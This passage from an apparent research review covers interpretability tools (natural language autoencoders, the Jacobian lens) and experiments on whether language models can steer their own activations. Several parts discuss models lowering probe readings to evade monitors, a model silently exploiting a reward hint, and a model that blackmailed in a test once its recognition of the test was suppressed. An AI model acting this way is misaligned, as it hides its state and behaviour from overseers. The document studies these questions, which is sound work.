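h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked reliably on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

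A further experiment suggests that the vector did more than make the model likelier to write "mouse", a word in the edited description. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in those instructions and steered at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, although the edit did not specify which number to write. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

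In both experiments the researchers chose the edit, but a model could just as easily write one. UK AISI's models had to choose from 40 ready-made vectors, whereas a model with a reconstructor could try any change it could describe. The results on false descriptions suggest that such edits could have unintended effects. If a reconstructor has learned to extract information from false claims, correcting one would also change the activation, and the new wording might not accurately describe that change.

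### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask something narrower about an activation: which words does it make the model more likely to say, now or later? Suppose somebody nudges the activation at layer ℓ and token t very slightly. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is the matrix that records how fast each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The team averages it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

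J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t.

The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and keeps the activation's general tendency to bring a word up. To read an activation h, the team then computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the model's own final matrix, "norm" rescales the vector and softmax turns the word scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used to trace the word "yes" through a model, is the same formula without J_ℓ. It treats every layer as if it already used the coordinates of the last one, and this works poorly in earlier layers.

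*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two methods on the open model Gemma 3 4B, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layers 22 to 24. In roughly the first third of a model, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the next word.

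The lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more words than dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could probably build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The *J-space* is the set of vectors one can build this way. In practice, it accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

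The lens also needs much less compute than an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors for the reinforcement learning of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model. Their NLAs write about 500 tokens for every activation they decode, and the researchers call it impractical to decode every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, describes fitting a rough Jacobian lens to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight processors, using only four texts. Once the lens is fitted, reading a token takes little more than two matrix multiplications, so a model could feasibly check itself at every token.

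### Swapping one word for another

To edit an activation with the lens, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the strengths of two words and leave the rest alone. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (3.0, 0.5, 2.0). The swap produces (0.5, 3.0, 2.0). Ordinary steering towards "ant" would have left "spider" in place at 3.0. Real word directions overlap, so the team calculates the two strengths s and a that best account for the activation and sets

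h' = h + (a − s)·v_spider + (s − a)·v_ant.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model must have used the edited concept as an intermediate step. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

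These successes depend on a small part of each concept's representation. For 90 such questions, the team made a vector for the hidden concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space readings at their original values, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

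The same split may help explain why models struggle to name an injected concept. The team made concept vectors much as Lindsey had and found that only 6% to 7% of their variance lay in the J-space. When the team injected that part alone, Sonnet 4.5 named the concept nearly as often as when they injected the word's own lens direction, which worked in most trials. Injecting the remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength. So most of an ordinary concept vector may do little to help the model name the concept. When the team injected nothing and prefilled the model's reply with a claim to have noticed a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", much as Lederman and Mahowald's models tended to say "apple".

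Swaps work less well as a general tool. The team replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. They failed more often when the original word was only weakly present in the lens, which gives some warning that an edit may not work.

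Even a successful swap affects only some of the model's behaviour. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This could seriously limit self-correction. If a model's overconfident phrasing is automatic in the same way as continuing a passage in Spanish, a swap might change the confidence the model reports without changing how it writes.

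### What outside researchers question

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* of neuroscience, a small shared channel in the brain that makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited several researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, accept much of the comparison. But they point out that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, which has yet to be fully demonstrated in the model. They also think 25 simultaneous concepts is a lot, since people can hold three or four. In later analyses that partly answered both points, Anthropic found abrupt transitions with ambiguous inputs and only about six distinct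 ideas behind the many overlapping words.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are less convinced that there is a single workspace. They find strong evidence that some of a model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but these might become available through many separate mechanisms. If all these representations pass through one shared system, lessons from edits that swap countries should also apply to other edits, such as swapping "certain" for "unsure". Otherwise, each kind of edit needs its own tests.

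The four also question using the model's vocabulary to define the space. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each get their own direction although they mean much the same thing, while a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "sheepdog", may get none. When Nanda and two students replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, and steering away from them made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar states, but the lens can't show them because no single English token expresses the idea.

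Nanda considers the lens good for generating hypotheses but weaker for confirming them. A reader of the review tested the lens as a detector of models that silently follow hints. It scored 0.746 on new examples, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, a smaller lead than the reader had required in advance.

Nanda thinks errors in the lens probably matter more for editing than for reading. A slightly wrong direction can still put the right word near the top of a list. But removing that direction from an activation removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to remove the rest also strengthens the part of the edit that is wrong.

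The results of such edits can be difficult to interpret, as in one of Anthropic's own. Sonnet 4.5 never commits blackmail in the company's test scenario, and the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the prompt. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that after the researchers removed these and related words from the J-space, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. They take this as a sign that recognising the test contributed to its good behaviour. Nanda thinks there is probably some real effect, but notes that the edit may also have stopped the model from writing such words, and that what a model writes about a test affects what it does next.

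### An experiment nobody seems to have published

No published experiment appears to have had a model read a decoder's verbal description of the model's own activations, choose an edit and then run with that edit in place. Researchers have built most of the parts needed for one. Sonnet 4.6 used NLA descriptions to investigate another model, but made no edits. In an online demo, *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a person can read the J-space of Qwen3.6-27B's latest response and choose an intervention to apply to the next message. Having the model do the reading and choosing instead would be a fairly small technical step.

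Turning activations into words would make the results harder to interpret. If software told a model that its activations contained "certain", the model might write more cautiously because it had read the message, whether or not the edit did anything. An experimenter would have to give the model the same message with and without the edit and compare the runs. The message could also distort the next reading, since Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it. The experimenter should also make some of the messages false. If the model asked for the same correction whether the message was true or false, it would be following the text it had been given. With an NLA as the decoder, some messages would be false by mistake.

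## Asking a model to hold a concept in mind or keep it out

A model may be able to change its own activations when asked, without a decoder or a steering vector. Suppose a person tells a model to copy a sentence about an old photograph while thinking about aquariums. The copied sentence should be the same whether or not the model thinks about aquariums, so an experimenter can check whether it complied by looking for a representation of aquariums in its activations.

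### Copying one thing while thinking of another

Lindsey ran this test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, with a second prompt that said "don't think about" instead. To measure the result, Lindsey compared the activation h at each token with the word's vector v, made in the same way as for the injection experiments, using their cosine similarity:

cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖).

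Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, its activations pointed clearly towards "aquariums" on some of the sentence's tokens. They pointed that way much less when Lindsey asked it not to think about aquariums. All the Claude models showed this gap, which was usually larger in the less capable ones. The gap opened in the second half of the network and narrowed near the end. At the final layer, where the word could influence what the model wrote, it was still detectable in the Claude 3 models but had faded to the baseline in Opus 4.1. In most models, the word stayed slightly above the baseline even when Lindsey asked them not to think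 about it.

Incentives appeared to work about as well as direct instructions. Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly when told "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" than when told that thinking about them would have a negative outcome.

The effect depends on more than having a positive or negative phrase near the word. Lindsey tried prompts such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", each paired with its positive version. Another prompt promised the model a reward or a punishment if the user did the thinking. All of these produced a much smaller gap or none, so it seems to matter that the model is the one asked to do the thinking.

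### The same test on 25 open models

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 open-weight models from seven families, with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences, such as "The clock on the wall was ten minutes fast", paired with ten concepts, including bread, milk and lightning. The team discarded trials in which the model copied the sentence badly.

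Their main measure is an effect size. For one concept at one layer,

d′ = (mean reading with the instruction − mean reading with no instruction) / (standard deviation of the readings with no instruction).

A reading is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, averaged over the copied sentence. The team averages d′ over the ten concepts and reports it at the layer where it is largest. Gemma 3 27B scored 6.08 for "think about", so the instruction raised the reading by about six times its usual variation between sentences. For "do not think about", the team reverses the sign, so a positive score means that the reading fell below its level when nobody mentions the concept.

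The results for seven of the models show how much they differ:

| Model | "Think about": rise (d′) | "Do not think about": fall below the no-instruction level (d′) | Ordering of four intensities (1 = perfect) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.538 |
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.472 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.346 |
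| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.136 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.059 |

The intensity column comes from prompts such as "Think at intensity 3 out of 4 about bread while you write". Most models put the four levels in roughly the right order. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the steps, so a model could score 1 with tiny differences between levels. Asking a model to think "intensely" was less reliable, and in Mistral Small 3.1 it made the concept weaker.

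Models had poor control over when and where they represented a concept. They could delay it until the end of the sentence fairly well, but were worse at placing it at the beginning or in the middle. They could not start thinking about it right after the fourth word or limit it to punctuation marks, and no model could confine it to a layer named in the prompt. When the prompt did not specify timing or location, the concept tended to be strongest on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens carry little information and so leave room for something else. This might also explain why Lindsey saw the concept spike on some tokens, with no obvious pattern.

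The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the team's six measures using a formula based on a geometric mean. Every model scored close to zero at targeting a layer, and nearly all scored close to zero at pushing a concept below its usual level. A model with zero on those two measures and full marks on the other four would get only about 0.59, so Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.538 is close to the practical maximum.

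The top-scoring model was surprisingly small and fairly old. Size predicted the score poorly, and within most families the newer models did worse. The team suggests that reasoning training might be responsible, or that control in newer models may have moved into less visible forms, such as the J-space. Their results give the second idea little support, because the Jacobian lens also detected the concept least well in the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B. The team says that every model could strengthen a concept on request, but the evidence is weak for the two GPT-OSS models. They scored only 0.74 and 0.83, and choosing the best layer after the fact produces a positive score even when there is no effect.

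Copying a sentence is easy, so a model may have capacity left for thinking about bread. To test whether harder work would weaken the concept, the team had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials at five levels of difficulty while thinking about a concept. The model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept stayed elevated through most of this range, but the team could not rule out that the effect had vanished on the hardest problems. Thinking about the concept didn't lower accuracy at any level.

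No developer is known to have trained any of these models to control its activations. Two of the models, both Olmo models, have public checkpoints from throughout training. Their overall scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.38 at its end, and post-training added only a few hundredths.

### Why "do not think" stops at the baseline

Across the 25 models, the median d′ was 8.1 for "think about" and 0.2 for "do not think about". The first instruction raises a concept far above its level in a prompt that never mentions it, while the second leaves it at roughly that level.

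A model told not to think about bread may have little room to go below the baseline. If nobody has mentioned bread, the reading along the bread direction is whatever the sentence produces. To get well below that, the model would have to write something like the opposite of bread into the residual stream, and the instruction doesn't require that. Gemma 4 31B is the only model that went clearly below the baseline.

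Lindsey, by contrast, found that the concept usually stayed a little above the baseline. Part of this gap may come from how the two studies measure the concept. For a concept direction of length 1, the dot product used by Kowalski and colleagues equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the length of the activation. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the instruction "do not think about" left the cosine similarity above its baseline, as Lindsey found, but also shortened the activations, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. With invented numbers, an activation of length 100 and cosine similarity 0.020 has a dot product of 2.0, and so does one of length 80 and cosine similarity 0.025. Some trace of the concept can therefore remain in the direction of an activation even when the dot product is near its baseline.

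The asymmetry also explains how well probes detected the concepts. The team trained a probe for each concept on separate text and set its threshold to give false alarms on 1% of the trials with no instruction. In nine models, the probes caught nearly all the "think about" trials, except in the two newest architectures. They caught only 5% to 21% of the "do not think about" trials. If "do not think about" had returned the readings exactly to their usual level, the probes would have flagged about 1%. They therefore did detect a trace of the concept, but it was usually too weak to cross the threshold.

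Other decoders gave similar results. In nine of 13 models, the Jacobian lens listed the concept among its top ten words on at least 76% of "think about" trials. In 11 of the 13, it did so on fewer than 10% of "do not think about" trials. With a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, the concept appeared in 32% of descriptions after "think about" and in none of 500 after "do not think about".

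Kowalski and colleagues describe this as evading the monitors, which is too strong for what they tested. To evade a probe, a model would have to keep using a concept while the probe's reading stayed low. The copying task didn't require the model to use the concept it was supposed to avoid. A model can copy a sentence about a clock without the concept of bread, and if that concept is absent, a low reading is correct.

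### What a request can change

The concept vectors in these experiments include everything that distinguishes "bread" from other words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked whether instructions affect the J-space in particular, which is a much smaller part of the activation.

Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" at the top of its list across a range of layers, along with words such as "imagine" and "thinking". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the prompt or in the sentence, so the model had done the calculation while copying.

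The researchers also asked models to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty", along with near misses such as 39 and 41. Silent counting was much less reliable than thinking about fruit. For Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the wording of the request.

The model keeps track of line length even when nobody asks it to count. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line in about the right place. Yet the lens showed no numbers during this task, and when the researchers swapped any numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the line break didn't move. When they asked how long the lines were, the count appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. They found this pattern across eleven passages. A request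 can therefore bring information that the model was already using elsewhere into the J-space, but the automatic process that breaks the lines doesn't depend on that copy.

Requests seem to have little effect on the activation outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model JavaScript code, told it to imagine that the code was Python, and compared its activations with those for real Python to see whether the instruction had made them alike. They ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. They report that they could not change the model's representation of the text outside the J-space in this way.

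The J-space also has limited capacity. Models could hold two concepts in it at the same token when asked, but they struggled to solve a multi-step arithmetic problem there while holding an unrelated concept.

### The white bear

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues described how people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They asked each model to describe a scene, such as an arctic environment, and followed the request with "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear" or nothing. They used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and trained probes to recognise each one.

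Probes could still easily detect the forbidden concept. At layer 12 of Llama, the average probe score was 0.90 when the researchers asked for the concept, 0.83 when they forbade it and 0.14 when they didn't mention it. The order was the same in all three models when the researchers forbade an indirect description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". This effect is weaker than the one in people, since forbidding a concept usually made it less detectable than asking for it did.

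These scores seem to contradict the results of Kowalski and colleagues because the two studies used different tokens. The Llama scores come from the tokens that name the concept, which appear even in a prompt that forbids it, such as "Do not mention white bear". At layer 0, before any attention or processing, a probe can only recognise the words, and the scores for asking and forbidding were both 0.802. When Ramnauth and Scassellati read only the last token, the forbidden concept stood out most in layers 1 to 4 and then faded in the deeper layers, while a concept that the prompt asked for stayed readable. That is much closer to what happened in the copying task.

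The study also reports that forbidden concepts leak into what a model writes, but its results don't give good reason to believe this. Descriptions written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written with no mention of it, with average similarities of 0.284 and 0.275. But banning something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the similarity even more, to 0.299. Prohibitions in general may change how these models write.

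### Control, or the effect of words in the prompt?

A request to think about bread contains the word "bread", and attention can carry a representation of that word to every later token. Lindsey finds this unsurprising. It is harder to explain why the representation is stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about". Lindsey suggests that the model tags some content as worth attending to, using a mechanism that developed to handle requests to talk about a topic. This mechanism would not require the model to be aware of its own state.

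Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model "Do not think about X" left the concept there about as often as merely mentioning it. When they instead told the model that X was irrelevant to the task, the concept appeared much less often than after a mere mention, in every model they tried.

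Kowalski and colleagues did not test a bare mention of the concept. Their baseline prompt leaves the concept out, so their experiment can't show whether "do not think about" removed a concept that the mention had brought in or whether the mention had little effect. Their low rates with the Jacobian lens also differ from those of Gurnee and colleagues, who found the forbidden concept at some token in nearly every trial of one experiment. The two teams used different models, prompts and rules for counting a detection, any of which could have caused the difference.

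Some of the results go beyond repeating words from the prompt. The word "seven" wasn't in the prompt, and Lindsey's control prompts contained the same concept words as the real instructions but had much less effect. Still, following an instruction is also an effect of the words in the prompt. For self-steering, it matters more whether a model checks the result and adjusts it. A radiator valve gives more heat at 3 than at 2 without measuring the room's temperature, and a model that thinks about bread more strongly at intensity 3 than at 2 might work the same way.

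One experiment hints at such checking. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about 40 different concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, using wording that hardly ever kept the concept out. While the model copied its sentence, the lens showed a word beginning with "fail" on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, before post-training, the rates were 17% and 30%. Neither model showed these words when told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively take this as a sign that the model registers its own failure, but they have not shown that the words depend on the failure, and the instruction alone might produce them. Removing the forbidden concept from the J-space during the task would help settle this, because if "damn" still appeared, it would not be a reaction to the concept's presence.

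## Showing a model a score computed from its own activations

In *neurofeedback* experiments, a model tries to change its activations and sees a score computed from them after each attempt, so it can check whether the attempt worked. Three teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Most of their apparent disagreement about whether models can steer their activations this way disappears once we separate what a model achieves by choosing its words from what it achieves when it has no choice of words.

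### Neurofeedback in animals and people

Brain researchers have used this method for more than fifty years. *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* (2024) recounts that Fetz trained monkeys in 1969 to control the firing of single neurons in the motor cortex. In a later experiment, a monkey learned to control two neurons differently from each other. Researchers have since found that people can learn similar control in brain areas involved in vision and memory.

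People can apparently learn this without knowing what the score measures. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), volunteers lay in a brain scanner and tried to make a disc larger. Its size depended on how well their brain activity matched a pattern linked to high confidence or, in other sessions, to low confidence. Each volunteer trained on each pattern for two days, with about 160 trials a day. The strategies they reported included counting, focusing on the disc and thinking about food. Months later, they did no better than chance at saying which group they had been in, but only nine people answered that question. In *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning*, Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans (2020) recommend measures of awareness beyond questionnaires at the end of an experiment.

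Feedback doesn't work for everyone or for every signal. *Neurofeedback* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants believed they were in a study of rewards, and only some of them shifted their brain activity in the way that earned more reward. In *Suppress Me if You Can* (2021), people tried to suppress the readiness potential, a slow brain signal that precedes voluntary movement, but could not.

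According to *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (2024), neurofeedback may require two skills, perceiving the brain state behind the score and changing that state. A model steering itself without a decoder would need the same two skills, and it might have either one without the other.

### Labelled sentences in place of a disc

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested monitoring and control in seven open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They chose a direction at one layer, averaged a model's activations over a sentence and took the dot product with the direction. They labelled the sentence 1 if the result was above the median for that direction and 0 otherwise. The model then read a conversation with up to 256 labelled sentences, all describing moral or immoral acts. In the prompt, they called the label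 "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence".

One direction came from a logistic regression probe that separated moral from immoral sentences, so it had a clear meaning. The others were *principal components*, directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Activations vary most along component 1 and very little along component 512. Most components have no obvious meaning.

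After the examples, the model had one of three tasks.

- In the reporting task, it had to label a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it had to write a new sentence that imitated label 0 or label 1.
- In the implicit control task, it got the same instruction to imitate a label, but the researchers prefilled its reply with a random sentence from the dataset.

For the control tasks, the team calculated

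d = (mean reading when imitating label 1 − mean reading when imitating label 0) / (standard deviation of the readings).

In half the trials they swapped the labels, so a model's general response to the digit "1" could not produce an effect.

Models labelled new sentences more accurately as they saw more examples. They did best on the morality direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones. A simple classifier with full access to the activations did far better than the models, which suggests that the models' answers left out much of the information in their activations. Explicit control followed the same pattern, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes pushed the morality score beyond the range that sentences ordinarily produce. Implicit control was present but much weaker, and close to zero in early layers. Both kinds of control tended to be stronger in larger models.

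Li and colleagues concluded that models can report and control only a small "metacognitive space" within their activations. To estimate its size, they divided a prompt's effect on the component it targeted by its average effect on all the components they measured. This ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, so they estimated that the space has between 32 and 128 dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. They compare this limit on control to a finding from neuroscience that animals learn more easily to produce patterns of brain activity within the range of their normal variation.

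The estimate is rough because the team tried only seven components, and its two bounds are the last component that passed and the next one they tried. The model's control also looks less precise than the word "control" suggests. Prompts that targeted an early component were usually less effective at moving it than prompts that targeted a different one, which would not happen if the model had separate control over each direction.

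### What the examples give away

The reporting task has the weakness that Singh and colleagues identified, since a classifier that sees only the input embeddings can do as well as the model. Aoki and colleagues make a similar objection to the explicit control task. If sentences with label 1 are about helping strangers and sentences with label 0 are about cheating, the model can shift its activations toward label 1 just by writing something kind. Anyone who had read the examples could write such a sentence without knowing anything about activations.

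Prefilling the reply doesn't fully solve this. The model reads the examples and the instruction before the prefilled sentence begins, so it may already have planned a moral sentence of its own. Its activations can still carry that plan while it processes someone else's words, much as Claude's activations contained "rabbit" before it wrote the line of verse ending in that word. Aoki and colleagues therefore don't accept implicit control as evidence that the model used access to its own activations. For oversight, though, it matters less how the model changes its activations. A monitor would still have failed if the model lowered its score by planning a kind sentence while reciting a cruel one.

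To remove the clues, the team told a model to maximise a score without telling it the rule behind the score, and had it reply with the same sentence on each of 50 turns. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. For sentiment, the model in the first condition saw the probe's probability of "positive" as a percentage, rounded down to a whole number. In the second condition it saw 100 minus that number, and in the third it saw a random number. A model that could control its activations should have moved them towards "positive" in the first condition and towards "negative" in the second. The team tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models at five layers, with about 250 sentences for each of the three concepts. They also asked the models separately whether the sentence was positive or negative.

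In the sentiment sessions, at the middle layer, the probe's readings and the models' own judgements became more positive in all three conditions, including the random one. Repeating a sentence and receiving scores seems to have this effect whatever the scores are. The team therefore compared the first two conditions at the last turn, which gave 120 tests across all the settings. After correction for multiple tests, 45 were significant in the right direction, many more than chance would produce, but they were unevenly spread. Sentiment accounted for 24 of them and truth for only 8, and Qwen3-8B had 19 while the larger Qwen3-32B had 6. All the effect sizes were below 0.5, which is small by the usual standards.

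The individual results further weaken the case for control. Sixty of the tests concerned the probe's readings, and 24 of these succeeded. In at least 11 of the other 36, the reading moved clearly the wrong way, with a p-value of 0.996 or higher on a one-sided test for movement in the right direction. Four of the 24 successes came from the first layer, where a model has done very little of the processing it would need to work out a strategy. The numbers in the conversation may affect the activations directly. For instance, a run of high scores is good news and could make a model's activations more positive even if the model hasn't learned anything about how to raise the score.

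Telling the models that a probe on their activations produced the score did not help. With that explanation in the prompt, 38 of the 120 tests were significant. The prompt still didn't name the concept, so the models had to find the right direction themselves. In the abstract published with the machine learning conference ICML, Aoki and colleagues wrote that the models did not demonstrate control. In the September 2026 version of the paper, they wrote that the models did not demonstrate *reliable* control, which fits the 45 positive results better.

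Aoki and colleagues had shown that a stricter test gives weaker results, but not why Li and colleagues' models had succeeded. The two experiments differed in several ways besides the fixed sentence. For example, one used labels and a single attempt, while the other used numerical scores and 50 attempts.

### A writer and a subject

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) list three reasons why a score might move as instructed and try to distinguish between them.

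1. The model chooses its sentences using clues in the conversation, such as which earlier sentences scored well. This requires no access to its activations.
2. The model chooses its sentences using access to its own activations.
3. The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

To test whether a model uses access to its own activations or relies only on clues, the team split the task into two roles. The *writer* produces a sentence, which the researchers insert as the *subject*'s reply. The writer then sees a score computed from the subject's activations and writes the next sentence. One model can fill both roles. If it uses access to its own activations when choosing sentences, it should move its score further than an equally skilled model acting as its writer can.

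In one session, Qwen3.5-27B was writing to get a high score computed from its own activations. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. The model then wrote a sentence about an ancient library, which scored 78, and one about a mysterious glowing artifact, which scored 21. An outside writer could learn just as much from those three scores as the model could.

The team used 42 different scores, which they call *readouts*, and chose most of them to have no obvious connection to the text. If a score measured sentiment, even a poor writer would soon notice that cheerful sentences score well.

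| Type of readout | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, morality or truthfulness |
| Principal component bands | 12 | A random direction among components ranked 20 to 200, 200 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | A direction in the part of the activations that a separate text-encoding model cannot reconstruct from the sentence |
| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply or abruptly the activations change from token to token |

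They took most readouts at one third and two thirds of the way through the subject. They put all the readouts on a common scale, where the median sentence scores 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles are 100 points apart.

### Separating control from drift

A readout can move simply because the conversation is getting longer. For every session with real scores, the team therefore ran at least one control session with the same instructions and random scores between 0 and 100. The *control effect* is

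τ = average of (readout with real scores − readout with random scores),

taken over all the sentences and readouts.

Even this can mislead, because real scores differ from random ones in more than their accuracy. Random scores jump around, while real scores for similar sentences tend to stay close together, and a steady run of numbers might affect a model's activations whatever it is trying to do. The team therefore ran every session twice, once with an instruction to maximise the score and once with an instruction to minimise it. The *objective difference* is

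τ(max) − τ(min).

Suppose a model is told to maximise the readout, which ends at 54 with real scores and 51 with random ones, so τ(max) is 3. When the model is told to minimise it, the readout ends at 52 with real scores and 51 with random ones, so τ(min) is 1. The objective difference is 3 − 1 = 2. Real scores raise the readout under both instructions, so the model fails to minimise it, but they raise it 2 points more when the goal is a high score. If both control effects were 3, the objective difference would be zero, and the 3-point rise would be a side effect of seeing real scores.

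### When the model can choose its words

The first experiment paired each of five models with itself and with every other model, in 168,000 sessions of 20 turns each. By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B stayed within one point of zero.

Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts, so the 24-point shift is not strong evidence of self-control on its own. The team used the 20 pairs in which the writer and subject were different models to estimate how skilled each writer was and how easily each subject's readouts moved. Adding these two estimates to the overall average predicts how far a model should move its own readouts if it has no special access to them. No model moved its own readouts significantly further than predicted.

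The results also limit how much the subjects could have been changing their own processing. A subject that did this would move its readouts no matter which model wrote the sentences, but the readouts of Gemma and Qwen barely moved when the sentences came from Mistral or OLMo. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that learning from clues in the conversation explains at least part of the large effects, and their data suggest that it explains most of them.

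Writers learned to move readouts that the team had designed to be hard to guess. Apparently a capable writer can work out what raises an obscure score from a few examples and numbers, even when the activations belong to a different model. This weakens a possible defense of the earlier work by Li and colleagues, which is that their principal components have no obvious meaning.

The comparison could still miss a small advantage from real control. A point or two would be hard to detect when the effects are 10 or 20 points and pairs of models vary naturally.

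### When the sentence is fixed

In their second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues tested ten models on 40 sentences and all 42 readouts, prefilling the same sentence on each of 30 turns. The model wrote nothing, so it could not use clues or inner access to choose better words. This was stricter than the version by Aoki and colleagues, whose models had to repeat the sentence themselves and made errors in about 6% of replies.

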